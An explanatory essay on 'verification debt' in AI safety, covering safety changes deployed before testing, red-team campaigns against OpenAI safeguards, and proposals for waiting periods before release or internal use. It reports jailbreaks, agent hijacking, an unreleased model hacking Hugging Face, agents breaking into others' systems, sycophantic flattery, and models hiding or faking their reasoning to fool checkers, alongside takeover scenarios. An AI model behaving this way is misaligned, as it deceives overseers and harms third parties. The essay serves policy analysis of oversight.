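# Verification debt in AI safety: when safety fixes ship faster than they can be tested

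## What verification debt is and how it builds up

Verification debt in AI safety is the set of safety changes put into use before anyone has adequately tested them, together with the testing they still need. A safety change is any alteration meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as more training for the model, a filter on its answers, new standing instructions, a limit on who may use it, or tighter containment while it works. Verification means gathering evidence that a change does what its makers intend and has not caused new faults. Changes can be released faster than they can be verified. For example, a developer can write a new instruction and send it to every user in one evening, but finding out how it affects the model's behaviour can take weeks.

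The word "debt" fits because the company ships the fix now and leaves the work of testing it for later. The fix may work well, but until someone tests it, the company is relying on a protection of unknown strength and making other decisions that assume it works.

### From fault to release

A safety change usually begins when someone finds a fault. The developer makes a change, testers try it out, managers decide whether to release it, and the company monitors how it performs after release. One case from April 2026 includes all of these stages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about to release its GPT-5.5 model. It gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, early access to the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for hacking.

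Those safeguards had several layers, according to the model's system card, the report on tests and protections that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) passed any conversation about cybersecurity to a slower model, which compared the reply with a list of threats and blocked it if it was dangerous. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that got the system to produce forbidden content on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

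OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside experts were also red-teaming the system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that those experts had found and confirmed. This is evidence that the safeguards worked against those attacks, but it doesn't show whether UK AISI, which had already broken an earlier version, could have broken the final one with another six hours of work.

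OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group nonetheless found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI released the model. The monitors kept running after release. Accounts that cross a set level of risk go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Verification debt is therefore a matter of degree. This fix was partly verified when it reached users, which is probably common.

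Routine updates follow a similar course, usually with less outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. Staff ran the candidate through sets of test questions, experienced employees chatted with it, and safety evaluations (repeatable tests of behaviour) mostly checked whether it would help malicious users. A small share of the public then tried it. In April 2025 an update did well on the test questions and with the trial users, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The good results had little bearing on this fault because the release process contained no test for sycophancy.

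### What takes hours and what takes weeks

OpenAI's repair of that update provides some of the best public timings for a safety change. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to introduce new problems.

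Repairs to ordinary software around a model can be just as quick. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in a given session. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it fixed them within one business day, but does not mention a retest.

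Access limits vary more in how long they take to introduce. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.5's riskier hacking abilities to users who pass identity checks. A company that already runs such a scheme can presumably move an ability behind it quickly, but building the scheme takes longer.

Retraining is usually the slow option. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI collected ideal answers for the model to imitate, then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. Engineers often tried many small adjustments separately before merging them into one model. OpenAI does not say how long a round takes. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, but that interval includes much more than training. A light round of extra training on a narrow fault, or on a small classifier, can finish much sooner,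 so retraining may take days or months depending on how much of the model's behaviour the developer wants to change.

You can't tell from any of this how long the testing will take. Adding a sentence to a system prompt, for example, is about the easiest change to make, but it can affect everything the model writes.

### What a test can answer

Testers may check whether the change works, whether it still works under attack, or whether it broke anything else. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

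The easiest thing to establish about a change is usually whether it works at all. To test GPT-5.5's refusal training, OpenAI measured how often the model followed policy on prompts outside its training data. Some prompts came from real conversations with identifying details removed, and others were synthetic, to cover important but rare situations. The testers chose hard cases, so the scores are not estimates of how often the model misbehaves in everyday use.

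Attacks are harder to test for, because an attacker can search for the one case the testers missed. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how easily testers can stop too soon. Its team at first believed that two software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, and it would have recorded a pass if it had stopped there. On further analysis, the team found a way around those protections by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

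This kind of testing also has to be repeated. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two met roughly once a week. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, correct how it enforced its policies, and train its classifiers further. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker in the process. Three other testing campaigns on the same class of safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, or about 125 working weeks for one person.

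A fix must also be tested for side effects, and this testing has no natural stopping point because a fix could affect anything the model does. A recent example involved a change unrelated to safety. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted its coding assistant to be less wordy, so it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the assistant's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, and the company shipped the line on 16 April. After users complained about the product, partly because of two other faulty changes, engineers began removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

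A safety instruction could cause the same kind of damage in the same way. The weeks of testing, which were not careless, missed the drop because the evaluations used happened not to include the one that would have shown it. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt.

Testing each change separately can also miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, may together have made the model sycophantic.

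### Where the term comes from

The term "verification debt" comes from software development, where it was in use by late 2025. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, gave his final keynote at the company's re:Invent conference on 4 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the ‘renaissance developer’*, 2025). In the machine-made transcript that Kazuya posted as *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Vogels explains that people who write code themselves come to understand it as they write, but when a machine writes the code, they have to rebuild that understanding during review. "That's what's called verification debt", he says, which suggests that the term was already in circulation. He named it as one of the two main difficulties developers raise with him about working with AI, along with hallucination.

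The term caught on among programmers because many recognised the problem. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar, which ran the survey, sells code verification, so it has an interest in showing this gap. However, an academic survey of 137 practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), found that a similar share, 55.5%, said they always verified AI-generated code before use, and 89.8% said they did so always or often. More of them reviewed the code by hand (78.1%) than ran automated tests (46.0%).

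People can miss a lot when they check a fix only by reading it. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev about a class assignment in which students had to fix a security hole in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed a confirmation procedure that sounded thorough but did not work at all. About 80% of the students lost marks because they believed it. This was only one class assignment, but it is unusually relevant here because the students accepted a fix for an AI system without testing it properly.

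Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) gave the term a more exact meaning in *Managing Verification Debt*, which applies it to scientists who work with AI. They define it as the validation work that someone must finish before others can rely on a claim, method or result, and credit the concept to a preprint by A. Zentner from the same year. In their account, debt begins when an unexamined AI-generated idea supports an experiment or becomes a premise for another claim. A scientist can leave such an idea unchecked for months without creating debt, so long as everyone treats it as provisional. To show the scale this debt can reach, they cite OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, some of which OpenAI later revised or withdrew.

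The same condition applies well to AI safety. An untested filter in a laboratory is unfinished work, and it becomes debt when the company switches it on and starts to rely on it, even if only the company's own staff use it before a public release. Celik and Al-Hashimi also concede that the metaphor has limits, since nobody can verify everything and trying to would stop research altogether. Much therefore depends on the word "adequately" in the definition. How much evidence is adequate depends on what happens if the change fails, so a filter against biological weapons needs more evidence than an instruction to be less flattering.

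*AI Debt* (2026), a related preprint about AI in professional work, argues that when people pass on AI output without checking it properly, the work of sorting it out falls to whoever receives it, such as a judge, teacher or client.

### Technical debt and AI safety debt

Both ideas borrow from technical debt, an older term for the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. When a team picks a quick design over a good one, every later change becomes harder. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of such debt in AI systems and sorts it into 31 types under seven headings, one of which is testing and quality assurance. It repeats a 2015 observation by Sculley and colleagues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others of their own.

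Verification debt differs from most of that list because the team does not know whether anything is wrong, whereas a team with a bad design generally knows the problem and has put off rebuilding it. Clearing verification debt means running tests, which may show that nothing needs to be rebuilt. Waiting also does a different kind of harm. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that every step that depends on an unchecked claim makes an error in it more serious and makes it harder to reconstruct why anyone accepted the claim. A safety team that has built five later changes on an untested filter faces both problems.

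AI safety debt is broader than verification debt. The 2026 position paper *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* defines it as "the cost of closing the accumulated gaps" between the safety approach an AI system actually has and the one it needs. A thoroughly tested filter that is too weak for its model leaves safety debt but no verification debt. A strong filter that nobody has tested may provide all the protection needed, but the company has no evidence that it does. Because evidence is arguably part of any safety approach worth having, verification debt is best thought of as part of safety debt.

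The position paper gives four properties that make safety debt harder to manage than technical debt, and each applies to untested changes.

- *Capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably.* Evidence goes stale as a result. A result for one model may not hold for its successor, or for the same model once it can browse the web and run programs.
- *Closing a gap may require solving open scientific problems.* A software team can generally clear its debts with enough time and money. A safety team may find that no good test exists for the thing it wants to know.
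- *The harms fall largely on third parties.* A company that lives with messy code pays for it in slower work, so it has its own reasons to clean up. The people an untested safeguard fails may have no connection with the company at all.
- *Adversaries and AI systems may actively exploit the gaps.* Messy code does not go looking for its own weak points. Attackers do, and a capable model pursuing a task may find and use a hole in its containment without any attacker's help.

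The second property fits the debt metaphor least well, because a debt normally has a known size and a debtor who could in principle pay it.

### How the backlog grows

Suppose a safety team ships 10 changes a month, and each takes 3 person-weeks to verify. If the team has 18 person-weeks available for testing each month, it can verify only 6 of those changes, so its verification debt grows by 4 changes a month.

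In general, if a team ships *n* changes a month, each needs *c* tester-weeks, and the team has *T* tester-weeks to spend, then

monthly growth of the debt = *n* − *T*/*c*

whenever that figure is above zero. Now suppose AI coding tools double the team's output to 20 changes a month and nothing else alters. The testers still verify 6, and the debt grows by 14 a month. Output has doubled, and the debt is growing three and a half times as fast, because the testers were already fully occupied and every extra change goes straight onto the pile.

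| | 10 changes a month | 20 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Verified each month | 6 | 6 |
| Added to the debt each month | 4 | 14 |
| Debt after six months | 24 | 84 |
| Tester-weeks needed to clear it | 72 | 252 |
| Months to clear it with no new changes | 4 | 14 |

To ship 20 changes a month without adding to the debt, the team would need 60 tester-weeks a month instead of 18, or would have to cut the time each test takes from 3 tester-weeks to 0.9. Even if the same tools also doubled the speed of testing, the team would verify 12 of the 20 changes and the debt would grow by 8 a month, twice the original rate.

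Ordinary software development offers some support for the assumption that making changes speeds up faster than checking them. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls verification "the new rate-limiting activity" in development, and one reason it gives is that AI-written code tends to look correct while doing the wrong thing. Safety testing is also limited by sample sizes and computing power.

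The example understates the problem by treating changes as independent, when 10 changes can interact in 45 different pairs and 20 changes in 190. Most pairs will be harmless and nobody would test them all, but some cause harm, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The example also leaves out ways that debt can disappear without testing, such as when companies roll changes back or retire the model they applied to (though the replacement model arrives with its own debt). Finally, it counts every change equally, although eighty untested adjustments of tone may be less worrying than one untested change to the containment of a model that can write and run its own code. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest tracking the number of unchecked items, the age of each, the consequences if it is wrong and how much else depends on it, and for a safety team the consequences surely matter most.

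Some verification debt may never be worth clearing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verification as measurement after the fact, on a limited budget. People can verify a task only if the cost of checking it, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is below *B*, the most anyone is willing to pay for the check. Automating a task makes sense if the cost of having an AI agent do it, *c*<sub>A</sub>, is below the wage *w* of the person who would otherwise do it. These conditions are independent, so if cheaper AI makes more tasks worth automating while the cost of checking stays the same, the amount of work that is cheap to do but too expensive to verify grows.

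People who accept this account of verification debt still disagree about what a company should do. Some would hold a release until its safety changes have passed their tests, because a safeguard of unknown strength is a poor reason to release a model to the public. Others would release partly tested changes and check them in use, because a known fault keeps doing harm during testing and real users run into problems that testers missed. There is also a case for spending limited testing time on the changes whose failure would do the most damage, and accepting that some of the rest will stay unverified.

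## The case for holding a release until its safety changes are tested

One reason to wait is that an untested safeguard can lead a company to take a risk it would otherwise refuse. Managers who would never release a certain model without a filter against biological weapons may release it with one, and the filter may turn out to be useless. An untested filter can therefore be worse than no filter. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

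The case for holding a release is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day once it decided to, but a rollback can't recover a stolen copy of a model or make someone forget how to culture a pathogen. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk. These include harm that arrives faster than anyone can respond and harm that is irreversible or takes extraordinary effort to reverse.

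A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that a safeguard has a serious fault that testing would find, *L* the harm the fault would do before the company could stop it, and *b* the cost of each week's delay, including what users lose by waiting. Holding the release for *t* weeks is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *b* × *t*

Suppose the chance of a fault is 5%, testing takes four weeks, and each week of delay causes 5 units of harm, for a total of 20. If a quick rollback would limit the harm from a fault to 100 units, the expected harm from releasing untested is 5, and the company should release. If the harm would be permanent and total 1,000 units, the expected harm is 50, and the company should wait. In practice nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a fault in an untested safeguard, which is a reason to test it.

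Competition gives companies a reason to test less than they would like. Suppose two rivals both think four weeks of testing is sensible. If one tests for four weeks and the other for only one, the second launches three weeks earlier and wins customers, so each is tempted to cut its testing before the other does. If a law made both wait four weeks before release, testing less would no longer get a model out sooner, and each company might as well use the wait to test.

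Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that the company dropped the pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem".

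Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level. It still announced a broad release, but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies made these judgments about their own models while preparing to sell shares to the public.

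However, a fixed waiting period would not ensure good testing. A company could still hire few testers to save money, or leave the model untested for four weeks and then release it. The rule would also apply only to developers subject to the law.

### Minimum test periods in codes, standards and law

Very little in existing rules would force a company to wait. The EU's Code does give a figure for how long evaluation should take. Appendix 3.4, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks and most methods of evaluation. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which makes the sentence firmer than it sounds. But the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the sentence does not require a company to keep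 a finished model off the market for those 20 days.

Other parts of the Code also give some support for holding a release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 as requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. A signatory is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also submit a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release.

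All of this applies only to companies that sign the Code, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself binds companies whether or not they sign. A signatory that gave its evaluators one week would presumably have to explain why, but the 20 days are better understood as a benchmark than as a legal minimum.

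AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, uses the same number with softer wording. In the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to evaluate "substantially novel systems". This describes how long the work tends to take, and a standard of this kind generally has legal force only where a contract or a law adopts it. The estimate is also limited to novel systems, and a fix to an existing model will seldom make it substantially novel, even when the fix is the part that most needs testing.

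Under both figures, a late fix can still get too little testing. Suppose evaluators get a model on the first day of a 20-day period, break its safeguards on day 15, and receive a repaired version on day 19. The 20-day requirement is met, even though they had only one day to test the repair. Something close to this happened with GPT-5.5, when the UK AI Security Institute broke an early version of the safeguards and then could not verify the final one. A minimum period protects against untested fixes only if it restarts when the developer changes something important.

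California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before publicly releasing a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The report must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force at the start of 2027, contains the same requirements. Neither law appears to set a minimum time for testing, so a developer that tested for two days could apparently comply by reporting this honestly. The prospect of public criticism may be some deterrent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further, with regular risk reports that at least one independent evaluator would review in public.

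### The risk that stays inside the company

When a company delays a model's public release, its own staff can still use the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the leading example. Anthropic put the first version into internal use on 24 February 2026. It revealed Mythos in April but held back every model of that class from the public, partly because it judged Mythos too dangerous, given its extreme skill at getting past cybersecurity defences. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Mythos itself was still unreleased in late June, four months after Anthropic's staff started using it.

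*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note the AI Futures Project published at about that time, argues that delays like this one may do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group concerned mainly with takeover, in which an AI system, or a few people who control one, seizes power from everyone else.

1. A company finishes training a model and lets its staff use it, including for AI research.
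2. The model helps to build a more capable successor, and so influences what goals the successor has.
3. The successor does the same for the next model, and after enough rounds one of them is capable of taking over.
4. A safety check before public release comes after the internal work that decided what that model wants.

If a model with bad goals has already automated the company's research, a check before release probably comes too late. The model may be able to appear safe during testing or to outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Someone may steal it, or the company may release it because it is so useful and a rival is close behind.

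A long delay also harms everyone outside the company. The public and most of the government see only the older models, so they have less time to understand and react to what is coming. Outside safety researchers have weaker models to study, and the company gains power relative to everyone else. The group thinks that giving early access to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did for Mythos through Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefit of a wider release.

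The note presents its view as tentative ("could easily change my mind"). It concedes that holding a model back probably reduces the short-term risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. A public model also helps rival companies with their AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. The note still says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a much higher bar for withholding a model than Anthropic's, since a model can do great damage to computer systems without threatening the world.

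How much the objection matters depends on what the safety change is for. A filter against biological weapons protects mainly against outsiders, most of whom cannot exploit a hole in it until the company releases the model. But tighter containment, or training meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators, has to work from the first day staff use the model. A rule that applies only to public release does not protect against flaws in these untested changes during the months of internal use.

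METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the same point before Mythos existed. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, but warns that internal use could carry unacceptable risks and that even a stored model could be stolen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses one serious case since then, a 2026 incident in which an unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, the saved version that outside testers have usually examined, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

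A test period that ends at public release would never begin for a model that its developer uses only internally. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, for generating data and for tasks the model carries out largely by itself. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

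### Making staff wait as well

The usual reply is to apply the waiting period to internal use too. The EU's Code already partly supports this, since its glossary counts a company's own use of a model as "use", and signatories commit to using their risk assessment to decide whether to proceed with it. However, the Code does not ban internal use during its 20-day period.

The most detailed proposal is Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026).

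1. A legislature sets a waiting period of X calendar days. Wang suggests starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training. For each one it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that training has set), and files it with an outside auditor.
3. For the next X days the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
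4. After X days, staff may use it for other work.

The hash identifies the version the company is testing. Even a small change to the weights produces a different hash, so a developer cannot file one model and quietly use a later one. The rule applies to a family of models once any of its checkpoints, even a partly trained one, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt, so the rule does not cover harmless ones. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify.

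Training can continue during the wait. Wang considered also blocking the next round of training, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also pile up and could produce a sudden jump when training resumed. The waiting period might need to grow, because in more capable models some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when a model works for a long time, remembers earlier tasks or acts as part of a large group.

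An auditor could make an exception in an emergency. If a model is doing serious harm and a developer has a newly patched model that might stop it, the auditor could authorise that named checkpoint for early use, but only to respond to that incident. The legislature or a standards body would then have a set number of days to confirm or revoke the decision. This is a sensible way to handle a hard case, but it means using an untested fix when the stakes are high, and revoking permission would not undo anything the patched model had already done.

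For ordinary fixes, the proposal can let staff use a faulty model before the repaired one. Suppose X is 10 and a developer files a checkpoint on 1 March. On 6 March testers find that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring, so engineers retrain it and file the new version on 9 March. Staff can use the repaired model from 19 March, after it has had the same ten days of testing as the original. But they could use the faulty one from 11 March, because the length of the wait doesn't depend on the test results. A responsible company would not use the faulty model, but a company in a hurry might use it anyway and tell its staff to be careful.

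The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so a developer could change the filters, system prompts or containment every day without filing anything. These are often the quickest safety changes to make, and an auditor would need a separate rule to catch them.

One way to deal with the faulty checkpoint, which Wang lists as an alternative, is to make the wait depend on results, so that the company has to show its model is safe before anyone can use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a related requirement during training. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power rely on, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration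 for now.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and might certify dangerous models as safe. A fixed waiting period is cruder, but anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. A minimum wait combined with a rule against using a model with a known serious fault would remove the oddity in Wang's version, although people would still disagree about which faults are serious.

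### What an internal wait would cost

Amodei proposed a narrower wait in November 2026, and Anthropic is trying a short version of it. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Engineers could still use the new model for other internal work, such as writing filters, from its first day. Wang's rule, read literally, would forbid that.

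The periods are hard to compare because some count business days and others count calendar days.

| Rule or proposal | Minimum time | Approximate business days | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4 | 20 business days for most evaluations | 20 | Nothing directly; it is a guide to adequate testing time |
| AEF-1 | 20 business days, "often necessary" | 20 | Nothing directly |
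| California's SB 53 | None apparent | None | Public release without a published report |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 10 | Research to make later models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 43 to 64 | The same research |
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 7, rising to 64 | All internal use except safety testing |

Wang's starting figure and Anthropic's trial both fall well short of the four weeks that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

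A company that waits while its rivals carry on may lose its lead. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would delay Anthropic's loss of control of its AI by only 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. This calculation leaves out anything the company might learn from 14 days of testing.

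Two more detailed estimates also suggest a modest delay. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The two estimates roughly agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

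Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They and Lifland see this as a weakness, since they want far more time before AI becomes extremely powerful. For testing, it is closer to an advantage. Each new model would be examined for two months before it is used to help build the next, and overall progress would slip by about four months. If the older model is nearly as good, the company loses little by waiting.

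These estimates leave out some drawbacks. A company learns about a model's faults partly by using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this objection has some merit, but would prefer that companies start with lower-stakes work than AI research. Wang's rule would also prevent safety teams from using the model, their best tool, while they were trying to repair it. A hold on internal use is also harder to enforce, because the public can see when a model is released but not when an engineer starts using it, and neither can an auditor who has only a list of fingerprints. Amodei and Apollo Research both want outside evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

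Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research, so a model too dangerous for the public would also be off limits to their researchers. Lifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that limiting the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would work about as well as a wait before internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Such a limit would slow the arrival of new models but would not by itself guarantee that anyone tested them.

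### The debate among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the models were far more powerful than the public versions and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Axios did not name these sources, and "many" could mean anything from a few dozen people to most of the staff.

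Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep frontier models for internal use and end their public release, which would make the gap that the AI Futures Project warned about permanent as a matter of policy. Several employees of leading AI companies felt that their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that profits would take priority over safety.

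OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Axios' sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden that reasoning, or written a false version to satisfy the people checking it. If that is right, extra weeks of testing will help less than supporters of a waiting period hope, because a model that can fool its testers in the first three days may still fool them after 60 days.

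## The case for releasing partly tested changes and checking them in use

Some people support releasing a partly tested change and checking it in use because holding back a fix leaves the original fault in place during testing, and because some faults never show up in testing. In this practice, usually called iterative deployment, a company releases a system in stages and uses what it learns at each stage to improve the system, its safeguards and the tests for the next version.

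OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this approach. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early models such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities called for. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disputes its account of GPT-2 and accuses the company of rewriting history, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*.

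For many fixes, releasing early does less expected harm than waiting for full testing. If a fault misleads 1,000 people a day and its fix needs four weeks of full testing, waiting means that 28,000 people are misled. Suppose a day of testing suggests an 80% chance that the fix works, and at worst it would double the harm. Releasing it at once then lowers the expected number to at most 11,200, even if nobody withdraws a bad fix. This no longer holds if the fix could introduce a much worse fault than the one it removes.

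A filter can also be useful long before anyone knows its full strength. In automated tests that Anthropic ran in early 2025, classifiers that screen a model's conversations cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The tests did not prove that the classifiers would stop a determined expert, but most people who try to misuse a model are presumably not experts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended iterative deployment at a conference in November 2026, after the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. He called those incidents learning experiences and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). Calling it the only way is too strong, since testers find many faults before release. Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed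 that AI companies agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up in ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). How much this would restrain early release depends on whether the safeguards must pass their tests first.

### What real use reveals

A popular AI system has far more conversations in a day than testers can run in months. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, but would occur ten times on average in a million real conversations. The table gives the chance that a failure occurs at least once, for an imaginary service with 10 million conversations a day.

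| How often the fault occurs | 10,000 test runs | 1% of traffic for a week (700,000 conversations) | All traffic for a day (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 99.9% | Nearly certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 7% | 63% |

These figures assume that test runs resemble ordinary use. Testers who already suspect a fault can look for it directly and do much better. The figures also count occurrences, and a fault can occur many times before anyone notices it.

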